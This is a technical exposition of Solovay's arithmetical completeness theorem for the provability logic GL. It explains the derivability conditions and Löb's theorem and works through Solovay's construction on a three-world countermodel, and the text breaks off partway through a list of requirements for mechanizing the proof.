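# Formalizing Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem for provability logic

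## What Solovay's theorem says about provability in Peano arithmetic

Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem, published by Robert Solovay in 1976, describes the general laws of provability in Peano arithmetic (PA). PA is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, with basic axioms for addition, multiplication and order, plus induction for every formula in its language. The theorem relates PA to GL, short for Gödel-Löb logic, a much weaker system that extends propositional logic with a box symbol meaning "it is provable that". It states that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with arithmetical sentences and reading the box as "PA proves that".

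The easy half of the theorem, soundness, is that PA proves every instance of every law in GL. Logicians knew this in the early 1970s. The hard half, completeness, is that GL contains every law whose instances are all provable in PA. Solovay proved this half. Many uses of the theorem need only soundness.

### Proofs as numbers

The language of PA has symbols for numbers and nothing else, so a statement about proofs has to enter it as a statement about numbers. Gödel's device was a code: each formula gets a number of its own, and since a proof is a finite list of formulas, each proof gets one too. Whether the number p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x is then a mechanical question. One decodes the list and checks that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. An arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) expresses this check, and the provability predicate is

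Pr(x) := there is a number p such that Proof(p, x).

For a sentence X, the notation Pr(X) abbreviates Pr applied to the code of X.

Pr(X) is a Σ1 sentence, meaning it asserts that some number passes a mechanical check. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because some number does pass the check and PA can carry out the calculation for that number. But PA may be unable to refute a false one, since a refutation has to rule out infinitely many numbers.

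"PA proves X" is a claim about PA, which a mathematician establishes from outside, while "Pr(X)" is a sentence of arithmetic that PA may or may not prove. In 1955 Martin Löb isolated three properties that connect the two, called the derivability conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, they replaced a more complicated set that Hilbert and Bernays had used in 1939.

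- **D1.** If PA proves X, then PA proves Pr(X). The proof of X has a code, and PA can verify by calculation that this number passes the check.
- **D2.** PA proves Pr(X → Y) → (Pr(X) → Pr(Y)). Given a proof of X → Y and a proof of X, one puts them end to end and adds the line Y; PA can show that the result is again a proof.
- **D3.** PA proves Pr(X) → Pr(Pr(X)). The argument for D1 is elementary enough for PA to carry it out.

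D3 takes by far the most work. To prove D1, one starts with an actual proof and calculates with its code. D3 requires proving within PA that the calculation would succeed for any proof of X, which means developing a fair amount of the theory of formulas and proofs inside arithmetic. D3 is usually derived from a more general fact, formalized Σ1-completeness, which says that for every Σ1 sentence X, PA proves X → Pr(X). *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026), which describes the computer-checked proof of Solovay's theorem, also takes this route.

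The list does not include the principle Pr(X) → X, "if X is provable, then X", because PA fails to prove most sentences of this form. They are all true, however, since every theorem of PA is true.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem: if PA proves Pr(X) → X, then PA proves X.

So PA proves Pr(X) → X only when it proves X. Löb found this while answering Leon Henkin's 1952 question about sentences that assert their own provability. For any such sentence B, PA proves B ↔ Pr(B), and therefore Pr(B) → B, so by Löb's theorem it also proves B.

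The proof needs the three conditions and the fixed-point lemma, which lets an arithmetical sentence refer to its own code. For every formula C(x), the lemma gives a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ C(code of B). Suppose PA proves Pr(X) → X. The lemma gives a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (Pr(B) → X). Then PA proves each of the following.

1. B → (Pr(B) → X), by the choice of B.
2. Pr(B) → Pr(Pr(B) → X), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
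3. Pr(B) → (Pr(Pr(B)) → Pr(X)), from line 2 by D2.
4. Pr(B) → Pr(X), because D3 supplies Pr(Pr(B)) whenever Pr(B) holds.
5. Pr(B) → X, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. B, because line 5 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines B.
7. Pr(B), from line 6 by D1.
8. X, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where X is the false sentence 0 = 1. The supposition is then that PA proves Pr(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which amounts to PA proving its own consistency, and the conclusion is that PA proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

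Once D1, D2, D3 and the fixed-point lemma are available, this argument doesn't use the internal details of Pr, such as the codes, the axioms of PA or the format of its proofs. It is therefore reasonable to set the arithmetic aside and study the abstract behaviour of "it is provable that" in modal logic.

### GL and its arithmetical readings

The formulas of GL contain propositional variables p, q and so on, a symbol ⊥ for falsehood, the connective → and the box □. The other connectives are abbreviations: ¬A is A → ⊥, and ◇A is ¬□¬A, "A is consistent". GL has three kinds of axiom:

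- every formula that has the form of a propositional tautology;
- distribution, □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A.

It has two rules. Modus ponens leads from A and A → B to B, and necessitation leads from A to □A.

Necessitation corresponds to D1 and distribution to D2. The counterpart of D3, □A → □□A, is not on the list because GL derives it, as Dick de Jongh found. The derivation applies Löb's axiom to A ∧ □A. Together, A and □(A ∧ □A) imply A ∧ □A, so □A implies □(□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)). Löb's axiom then gives □(A ∧ □A), and □□A follows. Löb's axiom first appeared in modal form in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

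To get from GL to PA one needs a translation. A realization is a function f that assigns an arithmetical sentence to each propositional variable and extends to all modal formulas by three clauses:

- f(⊥) is the sentence 0 = 1;
- f(A → B) is f(A) → f(B);
- f(□A) is Pr(f(A)).

The only freedom lies in the choice of sentences for the variables. Take Löb's axiom for a variable p, and let f(p) be some sentence X. Working from the outside in, f(□(□p → p) → □p) is f(□(□p → p)) → f(□p). The right-hand part is Pr(X). The left-hand part is Pr(f(□p → p)), which is Pr(Pr(X) → X). The whole translation is

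Pr(Pr(X) → X) → Pr(X).

If PA proves "if X is provable, then X", then PA proves X. This is Löb's theorem, expressed here as a sentence of arithmetic.

The formula ¬□⊥ abbreviates □⊥ → ⊥, which translates to Pr(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, this translation is equivalent in PA to ¬Pr(0 = 1), which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. This is the usual sentence for the consistency of PA, written Con(PA). The formula ¬□⊥ is letterless (it contains no variables), so every realization turns it into the same sentence.

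### The two halves of the theorem

Solovay's first theorem states, for every modal formula A:

GL proves A if and only if PA proves f(A) for every realization f.

Arithmetical soundness means that if GL proves A, then PA proves f(A) for every realization f. Arithmetical completeness is the converse, and its contrapositive is usually more convenient: if GL does not prove A, then there is a realization f such that PA does not prove f(A). In *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, Solovay (1976) called a modal formula valid if PA proves all its interpretations. He announced an axiomatization of the valid formulas and a proof that a mechanical procedure can recognize them.

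Soundness is easy to prove using Löb's theorem. We check that the axioms of GL translate to theorems of PA and that the rules preserve provability in PA. PA proves all tautologies and is closed under modus ponens. D1 gives necessitation, and D2 gives the distribution axiom. The remaining axiom is Löb's, which translates to a sentence L of the form Pr(Pr(X) → X) → Pr(X). By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show that PA proves Pr(L) → L.

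We reason inside PA and assume both Pr(L) and the antecedent of L, Pr(Pr(X) → X). D3 applied to the antecedent gives Pr(Pr(Pr(X) → X)). Applying D2 to this and Pr(L) gives Pr(Pr(X)). Applying D2 again, to Pr(Pr(X)) and the antecedent, gives Pr(X), the consequent of L. PA therefore proves Pr(L) → L, and hence L.

Soundness alone is useful. For instance, GL proves □◇p → □q. Since □⊥ implies □¬p, the formula ◇p implies ¬□⊥, which is □⊥ → ⊥. Hence □◇p implies □(□⊥ → ⊥), which implies □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and □⊥ implies □q. Translated into arithmetic, this means that if PA proved that even one sentence is consistent with PA, then PA would prove every sentence. The derivation is short and doesn't use codes of formulas. Arguments about agents that search for proofs before they act often work the same way, by deriving a result in GL and then translating it into arithmetic.

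### Why completeness is the surprising half

Solovay's theorem shows that any candidate law written with variables, connectives and boxes either follows from GL or is unprovable in PA for some choice of sentences. The soundness proof alone does not exclude laws beyond GL. Löb chose his conditions, D1 to D3, because they suffice for his theorem and for Gödel's, and before Solovay nobody had shown that they exhaust what PA can prove in general terms about Pr. There was some reason to expect more, since PA is a strong theory and Pr is a long and specific formula, full of detail about how a proof in PA looks. Some of that detail might have led to an extra schema that PA proves for every choice of sentences and that no one would guess from D1 to D3.

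The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives □p ∨ □¬p as an example. GL does not prove this formula, so by completeness there is a sentence X such that PA does not prove Pr(X) ∨ Pr(¬X). X is undecidable in PA, because if PA proved X, it would prove Pr(X) by D1, and therefore the disjunction. The same argument applies to ¬X.

No algorithm decides which sentences PA proves. But because GL is decidable, Solovay's theorem lets one decide mechanically whether PA proves every instance of a given propositional pattern about provability. Deciding GL is PSPACE-complete, and the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. However, Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that if one adds quantifiers to the modal language, the set of formulas whose realizations PA always proves has no reasonable axiomatization.

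When GL does not prove A, the theorem guarantees only that A is unprovable under some realization. Arbital's *Provability logic* points out that this does not determine whether A is provable under a given realization. As a trivial example, GL does not prove the formula p, but realizing p as 0 = 0 makes it provable. A stronger version of the theorem gives a single realization that makes every non-theorem of GL unprovable, but that realization need not use the sentences that a particular application is about.

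### Which theories and which predicate

PA is the standard example, but Solovay's first theorem also holds for other theories. In *The Logic of Provability* (1998), a chapter of the *Handbook of Proof Theory*, Japaridze and de Jongh state it for every theory T that meets three requirements: an algorithm can list T's theorems, T contains IΣ1 (the fragment of PA with induction only for Σ1 formulas), and T is Σ1-sound, meaning every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. For each such T, the box stands for provability in T.

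Soundness holds even if the theory is not Σ1-sound, but completeness can fail. For example, the theory T obtained by adding the false axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that T, which extends PA, is inconsistent too. So T proves the translation of □⊥ under every realization, although GL does not prove □⊥. If GL did, PA would prove the false Σ1 sentence Pr(0 = 1).

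Exactly how much arithmetic Solovay's theorem requires is unknown. De Jongh and colleagues showed in 1991 that completeness holds for Σ1-sound theories with induction for bounded formulas only, provided they also prove that 2^x exists for every x. Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026) start from this much arithmetic in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*. GL is still sound for a somewhat weaker theory, IΔ0+Ω1, which replaces exponentiation with a slower-growing function, but whether GL is complete for this theory is unknown and may depend on open problems in computational complexity.

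Solovay's theorem is about the standard provability predicate Pr, which satisfies D1, D2 and D3. Other formulas can pick out exactly the same theorems as Pr but obey different laws. For example, a Rosser predicate R is built so that whenever PA refutes X, it also proves ¬R(X). PA refutes 0 = 1, so it proves ¬R(0 = 1), which expresses PA's consistency when R replaces Pr. Saitou and Noguchi include this fact among their computer-checked results. *Arithmetical completeness for some extensions of the pure logic of necessitation* (2024) cites Taishi Kurahashi's result that for some Σ1 provability predicates, the only general laws are the tautologies and what necessitation adds to them, so even distribution fails.

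### Truth instead of provability

Some patterns are always true even though PA does not always prove them. One example is □A → A, whose realizations are the sentences Pr(X) → X. These are all true, since PA proves only truths. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves Pr(X) → X only when it proves X. It therefore proves the sentence when X is 0 = 0 but not when X is 0 = 1, in which case the sentence is equivalent to Con(PA).

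Solovay's second theorem identifies the logic of the always-true patterns. The logic S (GLS to some authors) has as its axioms all theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. The theorem states:

S proves A if and only if f(A) is true for every realization f.

S omits the rule of necessitation because a truth about PA need not be provable in PA. Adding the rule would make S inconsistent. From □⊥ → ⊥, necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow by modus ponens.

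S proves a formula A exactly when GL proves A from the assumptions □B1 → B1 up to □Bn → Bn, where □B1 to □Bn are the subformulas of A that begin with a box. MIT's Logic II course notes, also titled *The Logic of Provability*, prove this equivalence together with the second theorem. A decision procedure for GL therefore decides S as well.

### Finite models of GL

Applying completeness to a formula requires knowing that GL does not prove it. The standard way to show this is with a finite GL-model, which consists of a finite, non-empty set of worlds, an accessibility relation between them, and a truth value for each variable at each world. The relation must be transitive (if w has access to v and v to u, then w has access to u) and irreflexive (no world has access to itself). Connectives follow their truth tables at each world, and □A is true at w if A is true at every world accessible from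 w. If no world is accessible from w, every □A is true at w, including □⊥.

Löb's axiom is true at every world of such a model because the model is finite. If its conclusion, □A, is false at a world w, then A is false at some world accessible from w. If we keep moving from there to accessible worlds where A is false, we never return to a world we have left, because the relation is transitive and irreflexive. Since the model is finite, we must stop at some world v where A is false but from which every accessible world makes A true. Then □A is true at v, so □A → A is false there. Since v is accessible from w, the axiom's premise, □(□A → A), is also false at w.

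Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that these models describe GL exactly:

GL proves A if and only if A is true at every world of every finite GL-model.

He did so unaware that GL had anything to do with arithmetic, and de Jongh and Saul Kripke found the result independently. It also holds when only tree-shaped models are allowed. A single small model can show that GL does not prove a formula. The formula □p → p fails in a model with just one world, where p is false and □p is true because no worlds are accessible. The formula □p ∨ □¬p fails at a world with access to two others, if p is true at one and false at the other.

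Segerberg's modal completeness theorem relates GL to finite diagrams of worlds, while Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem relates GL to PA. Solovay's proof uses Segerberg's theorem to obtain a finite model in which A fails, then embeds that model in PA by constructing an arithmetical sentence for each world.

### Arithmetizing and mechanizing

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. The user enters definitions, states a theorem and supplies a proof, usually by calling small procedures, known as tactics, that reduce the goal to simpler ones. A small core of the program, the kernel, accepts the theorem only if every step follows by the rules of the underlying logic, so the proof must include in full the steps that a textbook would skip. For example, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022), in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL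 Light*, report that their proof of Segerberg's theorem in the proof assistant HOL Light required a series of preliminary lemmas that the standard textbooks only sketch.

The word "formalize" is ambiguous here, because logicians used it long before proof assistants existed. In the older sense, it means defining the notion of proof inside arithmetic with a formula Pr(x). It now also means writing a proof in a proof assistant such as Lean, so that a computer checks every step. Saitou and Noguchi warn about this ambiguity at the start of their paper and reserve "mechanize" for the newer sense. The least ambiguous word for the older sense is "arithmetize", which means expressing formulas and proofs as numbers and reasoning about them within arithmetic.

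Arithmetization and mechanization can each occur without the other. Solovay's 1976 paper uses arithmetization extensively, but none of it is mechanized. Maggesi and Perini Brogi mechanize a theorem about finite models, which doesn't require encoding proofs as numbers. A mechanized proof of Solovay's theorem requires both. For D3 alone, the computer has to check a proof that PA proves something about what PA proves.

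## Solovay's proof, worked on a three-world countermodel

Solovay's way of turning a finite GL-model into arithmetical sentences is the same for every formula that GL fails to prove, so one small formula is enough to show how it works:

A := □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q).

In arithmetic, A becomes the claim that whenever PA proves a disjunction, it proves one of the two sides. We can refute this without Solovay's theorem, since it fails for X ∨ ¬X whenever X is undecidable in PA. Solovay's method finds a counterexample using only a finite model, without any prior knowledge of undecidable sentences, and we can compare its result with the known one.

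Boolos treats both of Solovay's theorems in chapter 9 of *The Logic of Provability* (1993), which the MIT course notes call the definitive exposition. Later versions of Solovay's 1976 proof differ mainly in how they construct the sentences and how much they assume about PA.

### The model and the function h

The countermodel has three worlds. World 1 has access to worlds 2 and 3, which have access to nothing. The variable p is true only at 2, and q only at 3. Since p ∨ q is true at both 2 and 3, □(p ∨ q) is true at 1. But □p is false at 1 because p fails at 3, and □q is false at 1 because q fails at 2. So the formula A, which is □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q), is false at 1, and GL does not prove it.

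Solovay's construction adds a world 0 with access to all the others.

| World | Accessible worlds | True variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | none |
| 1 | 2, 3 | none |
| 2 | none | p |
| 3 | none | q |

Write i ≺ j for "j is accessible from i". The next ingredient is a function h that assigns a world to each stage 0, 1, 2 and so on:

- h(0) = 0.
- If n codes a proof in PA that h does not end at j, and h(n) ≺ j, then h(n+1) = j.
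- In every other case, h(n+1) = h(n).

To say that h ends at i means that from some stage on its value is always i. The Solovay sentence σ_i expresses this in arithmetic:

σ_i := there is a number m such that h(n) = i for every n ≥ m.

So h moves to j at stage n+1 exactly when j is accessible from h's current world and n codes a proof of ¬σ_j. The move is never ambiguous, because a proof proves only its last line and the sentences ¬σ_1, ¬σ_2 and ¬σ_3 are all different. In this model h can move at most twice, from 0 to 1 and then to 2 or 3. It can also move directly from 0 to 2 or 3, after which it cannot move again.

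The rule is odd because it lets h enter a world only when there is a proof that h will not stay there. Smejda's thesis *Provability Logic* (2011) repeats an illustration by the logician Sergei Artemov. A refugee may enter a country only by presenting a proof that they will not stay there forever, and may never return to a country they have left. There are finitely many countries, so the refugee must eventually settle somewhere. If they settle outside their home country, the proof they presented to enter that country had a false conclusion. An honest refugee therefore never leaves home, just as h never leaves 0.

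### Removing the circularity

The definition of h mentions the sentences σ_j, and each σ_j mentions h. Once we have the text of these sentences, we can calculate h(n+1) by comparing the last line of the proof coded by n with the text of ¬σ_j, without knowing whether σ_j is true. The difficulty is writing the sentences, since their text has to contain a definition of h, which has to contain that same text.

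The MIT notes solve this with the fixed-point lemma. They begin with a function that does not refer to itself. Let z be the code of any formula F(x) with one free variable, and define g(n, z) by

- g(0, z) = 0;
- g(n+1, z) = j if n codes a proof of F(j) and g(n, z) ≺ j;
- g(n+1, z) = g(n, z) otherwise.

This is an ordinary definition by recursion. PA can express it using codes for finite sequences, and can prove that g obeys the three clauses. The fixed-point lemma also has a version for formulas with a free variable. Applied to g, it supplies a formula σ(x) such that PA proves, for every x,

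σ(x) ↔ g(n, c) = x for all sufficiently large n,

where c is the code of the formula ¬σ(x). Now set h(n) := g(n, c), and let σ_i be σ(i). By the second clause for g, h moves to an accessible world j exactly when it meets a proof of ¬σ(j), which is ¬σ_j. The notes number the worlds so that accessible worlds always have higher numbers, and they describe σ(x) in terms of the greatest value of the function instead of its final value. The two coincide, because under that numbering the values never decrease.

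We can also construct all the sentences at once. Becker and Sierra Miranda use a version of the fixed-point lemma that takes formulas P_1 to P_n and gives sentences S_1 to S_n such that the theory proves each S_i ↔ P_i(codes of S_1 to S_n). In *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL*, Henk likewise obtains h from a generalized fixed-point lemma.

Smejda, whose presentation stays close to Solovay's paper, instead uses the recursion theorem from computability theory, which allows a program to use its own code as data. One can compute the text of σ_j from a program for h, so a program with access to its own code can check whether n codes a proof of ¬σ_j. Japaridze and de Jongh also take this route, and point out that it needs a formalized version of the recursion theorem. The formalization is needed because PA itself has to prove that h obeys its rules.

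### What PA proves about the end of h

The next three lemmas all have the form "PA proves that...", and their arguments describe proofs inside PA. These proofs may use induction and the derivability conditions, but not the assumption that PA's theorems are true, or even that PA is consistent.

**Limit lemma (inside PA).** PA proves that exactly one of σ_0, σ_1, σ_2 and σ_3 holds.

If h ever reaches 2 or 3, it stays there, since no world is accessible from either. PA proves this by induction on the stages. If h ever reaches 1, it either stays there forever or moves to 2 or 3, where it stays. Since h starts at 0, it either remains there or moves to 1, 2 or 3. So h eventually settles at some world. It cannot settle at two worlds, because it would then have two values at every sufficiently late stage. For a larger model, Japaridze and de Jongh argue in the same order, beginning with the worlds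 that have no access to others and working back to 0.

**Consistency lemma (inside PA).** If i ≺ j, then PA proves σ_i → ¬Pr(¬σ_j).

Suppose h stays at i from stage m on and ¬σ_j has a proof. Then ¬σ_j has proofs with arbitrarily large codes, because one can lengthen a proof by inserting irrelevant axioms before the last line. Let n be the code of such a proof, with n at least m. Then h(n) = i, j is accessible from i, and n codes a proof of ¬σ_j, so the rule gives h(n+1) = j. Since no world is accessible from itself, j differs from i, which contradicts the assumption that h stays at i.

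In the example, the lemma covers five pairs of worlds. If h ends at 0, PA refutes none of σ_1, σ_2 and σ_3. If it ends at 1, PA refutes neither σ_2 nor σ_3.

**Provability lemma (inside PA).** PA proves σ_1 → Pr(σ_2 ∨ σ_3), σ_2 → Pr(0 = 1) and σ_3 → Pr(0 = 1).

The lemma for any finite model is that if i is not 0, then σ_i implies that PA proves the disjunction of the sentences σ_j with i ≺ j. If no world is accessible from i, the disjunction is empty and 0 = 1 takes its place.

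To prove the claim about σ_1, assume that h ends at 1. Two facts follow.

1. There is a stage n with h(n) = 1. This is a Σ1 sentence, since calculating h(n) is a mechanical task. By formalized Σ1-completeness, it is provable that h reaches 1. PA also proves that if h reaches 1, then it ends at 1, 2 or 3. By D1 and D2, we get Pr(σ_1 ∨ σ_2 ∨ σ_3).
2. Since h started at 0, it must have moved to 1 at some stage. According to the rule, this happened because a number coded a proof of ¬σ_1. So we have Pr(¬σ_1).

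The two facts give Pr(σ_2 ∨ σ_3) by D2. If h ends at 2, then it provably reaches 2 and hence provably ends there, so Pr(σ_2) holds. Pr(¬σ_2) also holds, because h could move to 2 only given a proof of ¬σ_2. Pr(0 = 1) follows, and the same argument applies to σ_3.

The proof of fact 1 requires formalized Σ1-completeness in general. D3 alone is not enough, because the sentence "h reaches 1" does not have the form Pr(X).

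Fact 2 fails for world 0 because h starts there without needing a proof of ¬σ_0. This exception is the reason for adding the extra world. If h started at 1, nothing would guarantee the provability lemma for world 1, which the rest of the proof depends on.

### The four sentences in familiar terms

The three lemmas largely determine what the Solovay sentences mean in this example. PA proves that σ_2 ∨ σ_3 is equivalent to Pr(0 = 1), the statement that PA is inconsistent. The provability lemma shows that σ_2 ∨ σ_3 implies Pr(0 = 1). Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it refutes every sentence, so h cannot end at 0 or 1 by the consistency lemma.

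σ_1 is equivalent to Con(PA) ∧ Pr(¬Con(PA)), meaning that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. If h ends at 1, it does not end at 2 or 3, so PA is consistent. The provability lemma also gives Pr(σ_2 ∨ σ_3), which is equivalent to Pr(¬Con(PA)). Conversely, suppose PA is consistent but proves ¬Con(PA). Since PA is consistent, h does not end at 2 or 3. Since σ_1 implies Con(PA), PA also proves ¬σ_1, so by the consistency lemma h does not end at 0. Therefore h must end at 1.

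What is left for σ_0 is ¬Pr(¬Con(PA)), the statement that PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

Only the division between σ_2 and σ_3 is new. If PA is inconsistent, then both ¬σ_2 and ¬σ_3 have proofs, and h ends at 2 if the smallest proof of ¬σ_2 comes before that of ¬σ_3, and at 3 otherwise. Before either proof appears, h is at 0 or 1, and both can access 2 and 3. The fixed points are therefore needed only to split a single false statement, "PA is inconsistent", into two cases in a sufficiently balanced way. *Solovay Completeness without Fixed Points* (Pakhomov, 2016) splits it explicitly for an equivalent modal formula, according to whether a number computed from the smallest proof of 0 = 1 is even or odd.

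### Where h actually ends

The remaining facts about h are about what is true and what PA fails to prove, so we argue for them outside PA.

**σ_0 is true (outside PA, using Σ1-soundness).** We rule out the other three worlds.

If h ended at 2 or 3, the reasoning behind the provability lemma, applied to the actual function and actual proofs, would show that PA proves 0 = 1. But 0 = 1 is a false Σ1 sentence, so a Σ1-sound theory does not prove it.

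Suppose h ended at 1. By the same reasoning, PA would prove σ_2 ∨ σ_3, and therefore that h reaches 2 or 3. This is a Σ1 sentence, so it would be true by Σ1-soundness, and h would leave 1, contrary to the supposition. Since h must end somewhere, it ends at 0.

The argument is shorter if we assume that all theorems of PA are true. If h ended at a world i other than 0, it would have moved there because PA proved ¬σ_i, and this theorem would be false. Japaridze and de Jongh argue this way, although they state the theorem for all Σ1-sound theories. For a theory that is only Σ1-sound, the argument needs an extra step, because ¬σ_1 is not a Σ1 sentence. ¬σ_1 means that h either never reaches 1 or later leaves it, and the first case is a claim about all stages. The MIT notes therefore give the longer argument, which applies Σ1-soundness only to the statement that h reaches some further world.

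**PA does not refute σ_1 (argued outside PA).** The function h ends at 0, so it never moves. If n coded a proof of ¬σ_1, then h(n+1) would be 1, because h(n) = 0 and 0 ≺ 1. So no such proof exists. The same argument shows that PA refutes neither σ_2 nor σ_3, although both are false.

So h is the constant function 0. PA proves h(n) = 0 for each particular n, but it cannot prove that h is always 0. If PA proved σ_0, then by the consistency lemma it would prove ¬Pr(¬σ_1), that is, that some sentence has no proof. PA would then prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Henk lists the undecidability of every Solovay sentence among their basic properties.

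For the same reason, these last two steps cannot be carried out in PA. Smejda remarks that the argument for the consistency of the Solovay sentences "cannot be completely formalized in PA". PA proves that if h ends at 0, then ¬σ_1 has no proof. But PA does not prove that h ends at 0, so the proof has to rely on an assumption about PA for this.

For this formula, an assumption weaker than Σ1-soundness is enough. Let T be a theory that extends PA, and let Pr and Con refer to T. Refuting σ_1 then means proving Pr(¬Con(T)) → ¬Con(T), and by Löb's theorem T proves this only if it proves ¬Con(T). So it is enough that T does not prove its own inconsistency. PA + ¬Con(PA) does prove its own inconsistency, and completeness fails for it. Models with longer chains of worlds require more, for instance that T does not prove Pr(Pr(0 = 1)). If T is Σ1-sound, the sentences that T must not prove are all false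 Σ1 sentences, so Σ1-soundness suffices for every finite model.

### From worlds to formulas

It remains to choose sentences for p and q. The general rule is to realize a variable as the disjunction of the σ_i for the worlds i where the variable is true. Here each variable is true at one world, so

f(p) := σ_2 and f(q) := σ_3.

The MIT notes compare this with finding a propositional formula for a given truth table. One describes each line of the table, then takes the disjunction of the descriptions of the lines where the formula should be true. The Solovay sentences likewise describe the worlds. Truth tables have no counterpart to the box, however, so the sentences need the properties in the consistency and provability lemmas.

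**Truth lemma.** Let i be one of the worlds 1, 2 and 3, and let B be a modal formula. If B is true at i, then PA proves σ_i → f(B). If B is false at i, then PA proves σ_i → ¬f(B). The proof is by induction outside PA, and each step is a proof inside PA.

The proof is by induction on the formula. If a variable is true at i, σ_i is one of the disjuncts of its realization. If it is false at i, the result follows from the limit lemma, because σ_i excludes every other Solovay sentence. The propositional connectives are routine. The remaining case is □B, where we may assume the lemma for B.

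Suppose □B is true at i. Then B is true at every world j with i ≺ j, and PA proves σ_j → f(B) for each such j. So PA proves that the disjunction of these σ_j implies f(B). By D1 and D2, PA also proves that if the disjunction is provable, then so is f(B). PA proves that σ_i implies the provability of the disjunction, by the provability lemma, and therefore proves σ_i → Pr(f(B)).

Suppose instead that □B is false at i. Then B is false at some world j with i ≺ j, and PA proves σ_j → ¬f(B), or equivalently f(B) → ¬σ_j. By D1 and D2, PA proves Pr(f(B)) → Pr(¬σ_j). The consistency lemma gives σ_i → ¬Pr(¬σ_j), so PA proves σ_i → ¬Pr(f(B)).

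For the formula A at world 1, the induction yields the following.

| Formula | Truth at world 1 | What PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(p ∨ q) | true | σ_1 → Pr(σ_2 ∨ σ_3) | provability lemma |
| □p | false | σ_1 → ¬Pr(σ_2) | σ_2 implies ¬σ_3, and σ_1 implies ¬Pr(¬σ_3) |
| □q | false | σ_1 → ¬Pr(σ_3) | σ_3 implies ¬σ_2, and σ_1 implies ¬Pr(¬σ_2) |
| A | false | σ_1 → ¬f(A) | propositional logic |

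The translation f(A) is the sentence

Pr(σ_2 ∨ σ_3) → (Pr(σ_2) ∨ Pr(σ_3)).

The concluding argument takes place outside PA. PA proves σ_1 → ¬f(A), so if it also proved f(A), it would prove ¬σ_1. But PA does not prove ¬σ_1, so it does not prove f(A).

The argument extends to any formula that GL does not prove. Segerberg's theorem supplies a finite GL-model in which the formula fails at some world. We call this world 1, discard every other world that is not accessible from it, and add world 0 as before. The same definitions and lemmas then apply. Smejda's proof of Segerberg's theorem gives a countermodel with at most 2^l worlds for any unprovable formula of length l.

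Models of PA give another way to picture the result. Since PA does not refute σ_1, some structure satisfies all the axioms of PA together with σ_1. It contains non-standard numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of ¬σ_1" without coding any actual proof. In this structure h leaves 0 at a non-standard stage and ends at 1. Henk takes all models of PA in which σ_0 is false and defines an accessibility relation between them. Each of these models satisfies exactly one of the remaining Solovay sentences. Henk proves that, under this relation, a model satisfying σ_i behaves like world i of the original finite model. This proof still uses Solovay's sentences.

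### The second theorem

PA does not prove f(A), but f(A) is true. Its antecedent states that PA proves σ_2 ∨ σ_3. In PA, that disjunction is equivalent to Pr(0 = 1), a false Σ1 sentence. PA proves no false Σ1 sentence, so the antecedent is false and the implication is true. The construction therefore shows that some instance of A is unprovable, but not that any instance is false. Solovay's second theorem, about the logic S, requires a false instance for every formula that S does not prove.

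The change needed is in the choice of model. If S does not prove A, then GL does not derive A from the formulas □B → B, where □B is a subformula of A. For our A these are

- □(p ∨ q) → (p ∨ q);
- □p → p;
- □q → q.

So there is a finite GL-model with a world where all three are true and A is false. We can get one from the earlier model by also making p true at world 1, where □(p ∨ q) was true but p ∨ q was false. Now both are true there, while □p is still false because of world 3 and □q because of world 2.

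Now h can start at the root of the countermodel itself. Japaridze and de Jongh do this, while the MIT notes keep the additional world and give each variable the same truth value there as at world 1. In the version without an additional world, rename the root 0. It has access to 2 and 3, p is true at 0 and 2, and q is true at 3. This gives a new function h and new sentences σ_0, σ_2 and σ_3, for which the earlier lemmas hold as before. In particular, σ_0 is true. The realization is

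f(p) := σ_0 ∨ σ_2 and f(q) := σ_3.

The truth lemma now has to cover world 0 as well, at least for the subformulas of A. If □B is false at 0, the old argument still works, because the consistency lemma includes world 0. The provability lemma excludes world 0, so the case where □B is true at 0 needs a new argument, which uses the formulas □B → B. Since □B is true at 0, B is true at every other world, and since □B → B is true at 0, B is also true at 0. By the induction, PA proves σ_i → f(B) for every world i. The limit lemma states that one of the σ_i must hold, so PA proves f(B). D1 then gives Pr(f(B)).

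So PA proves σ_0 → ¬f(A). In the first theorem, the corresponding fact about σ_1 showed only that f(A) is unprovable, because σ_1 is false. But σ_0 is true, so f(A) is false. This inference requires the theorem σ_0 → ¬f(A) to be true, and that theorem is not a Σ1 sentence. The MIT notes therefore make a stronger assumption for the second theorem, that all theorems of the theory are true.

In the example, f(p) is σ_0 ∨ σ_2 and f(q) is σ_3. By the limit lemma, PA proves f(p) ∨ f(q), and f(p) is equivalent to ¬σ_3. PA proves neither f(p) nor f(q), so the false instance is the simple counterexample given by an undecidable sentence and its negation.

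## Earlier machine-checked results and where each stopped

A mechanized proof of Solovay's theorem requires five substantial pieces of work:

- a provability predicate Pr written out for a particular theory, with proofs of D1 and D2;
- D3, which in practice means showing that the theory proves X → Pr(X) for every Σ1 sentence X;
- a fixed-point lemma that can produce several sentences at once, since the Solovay sentences refer to one another;
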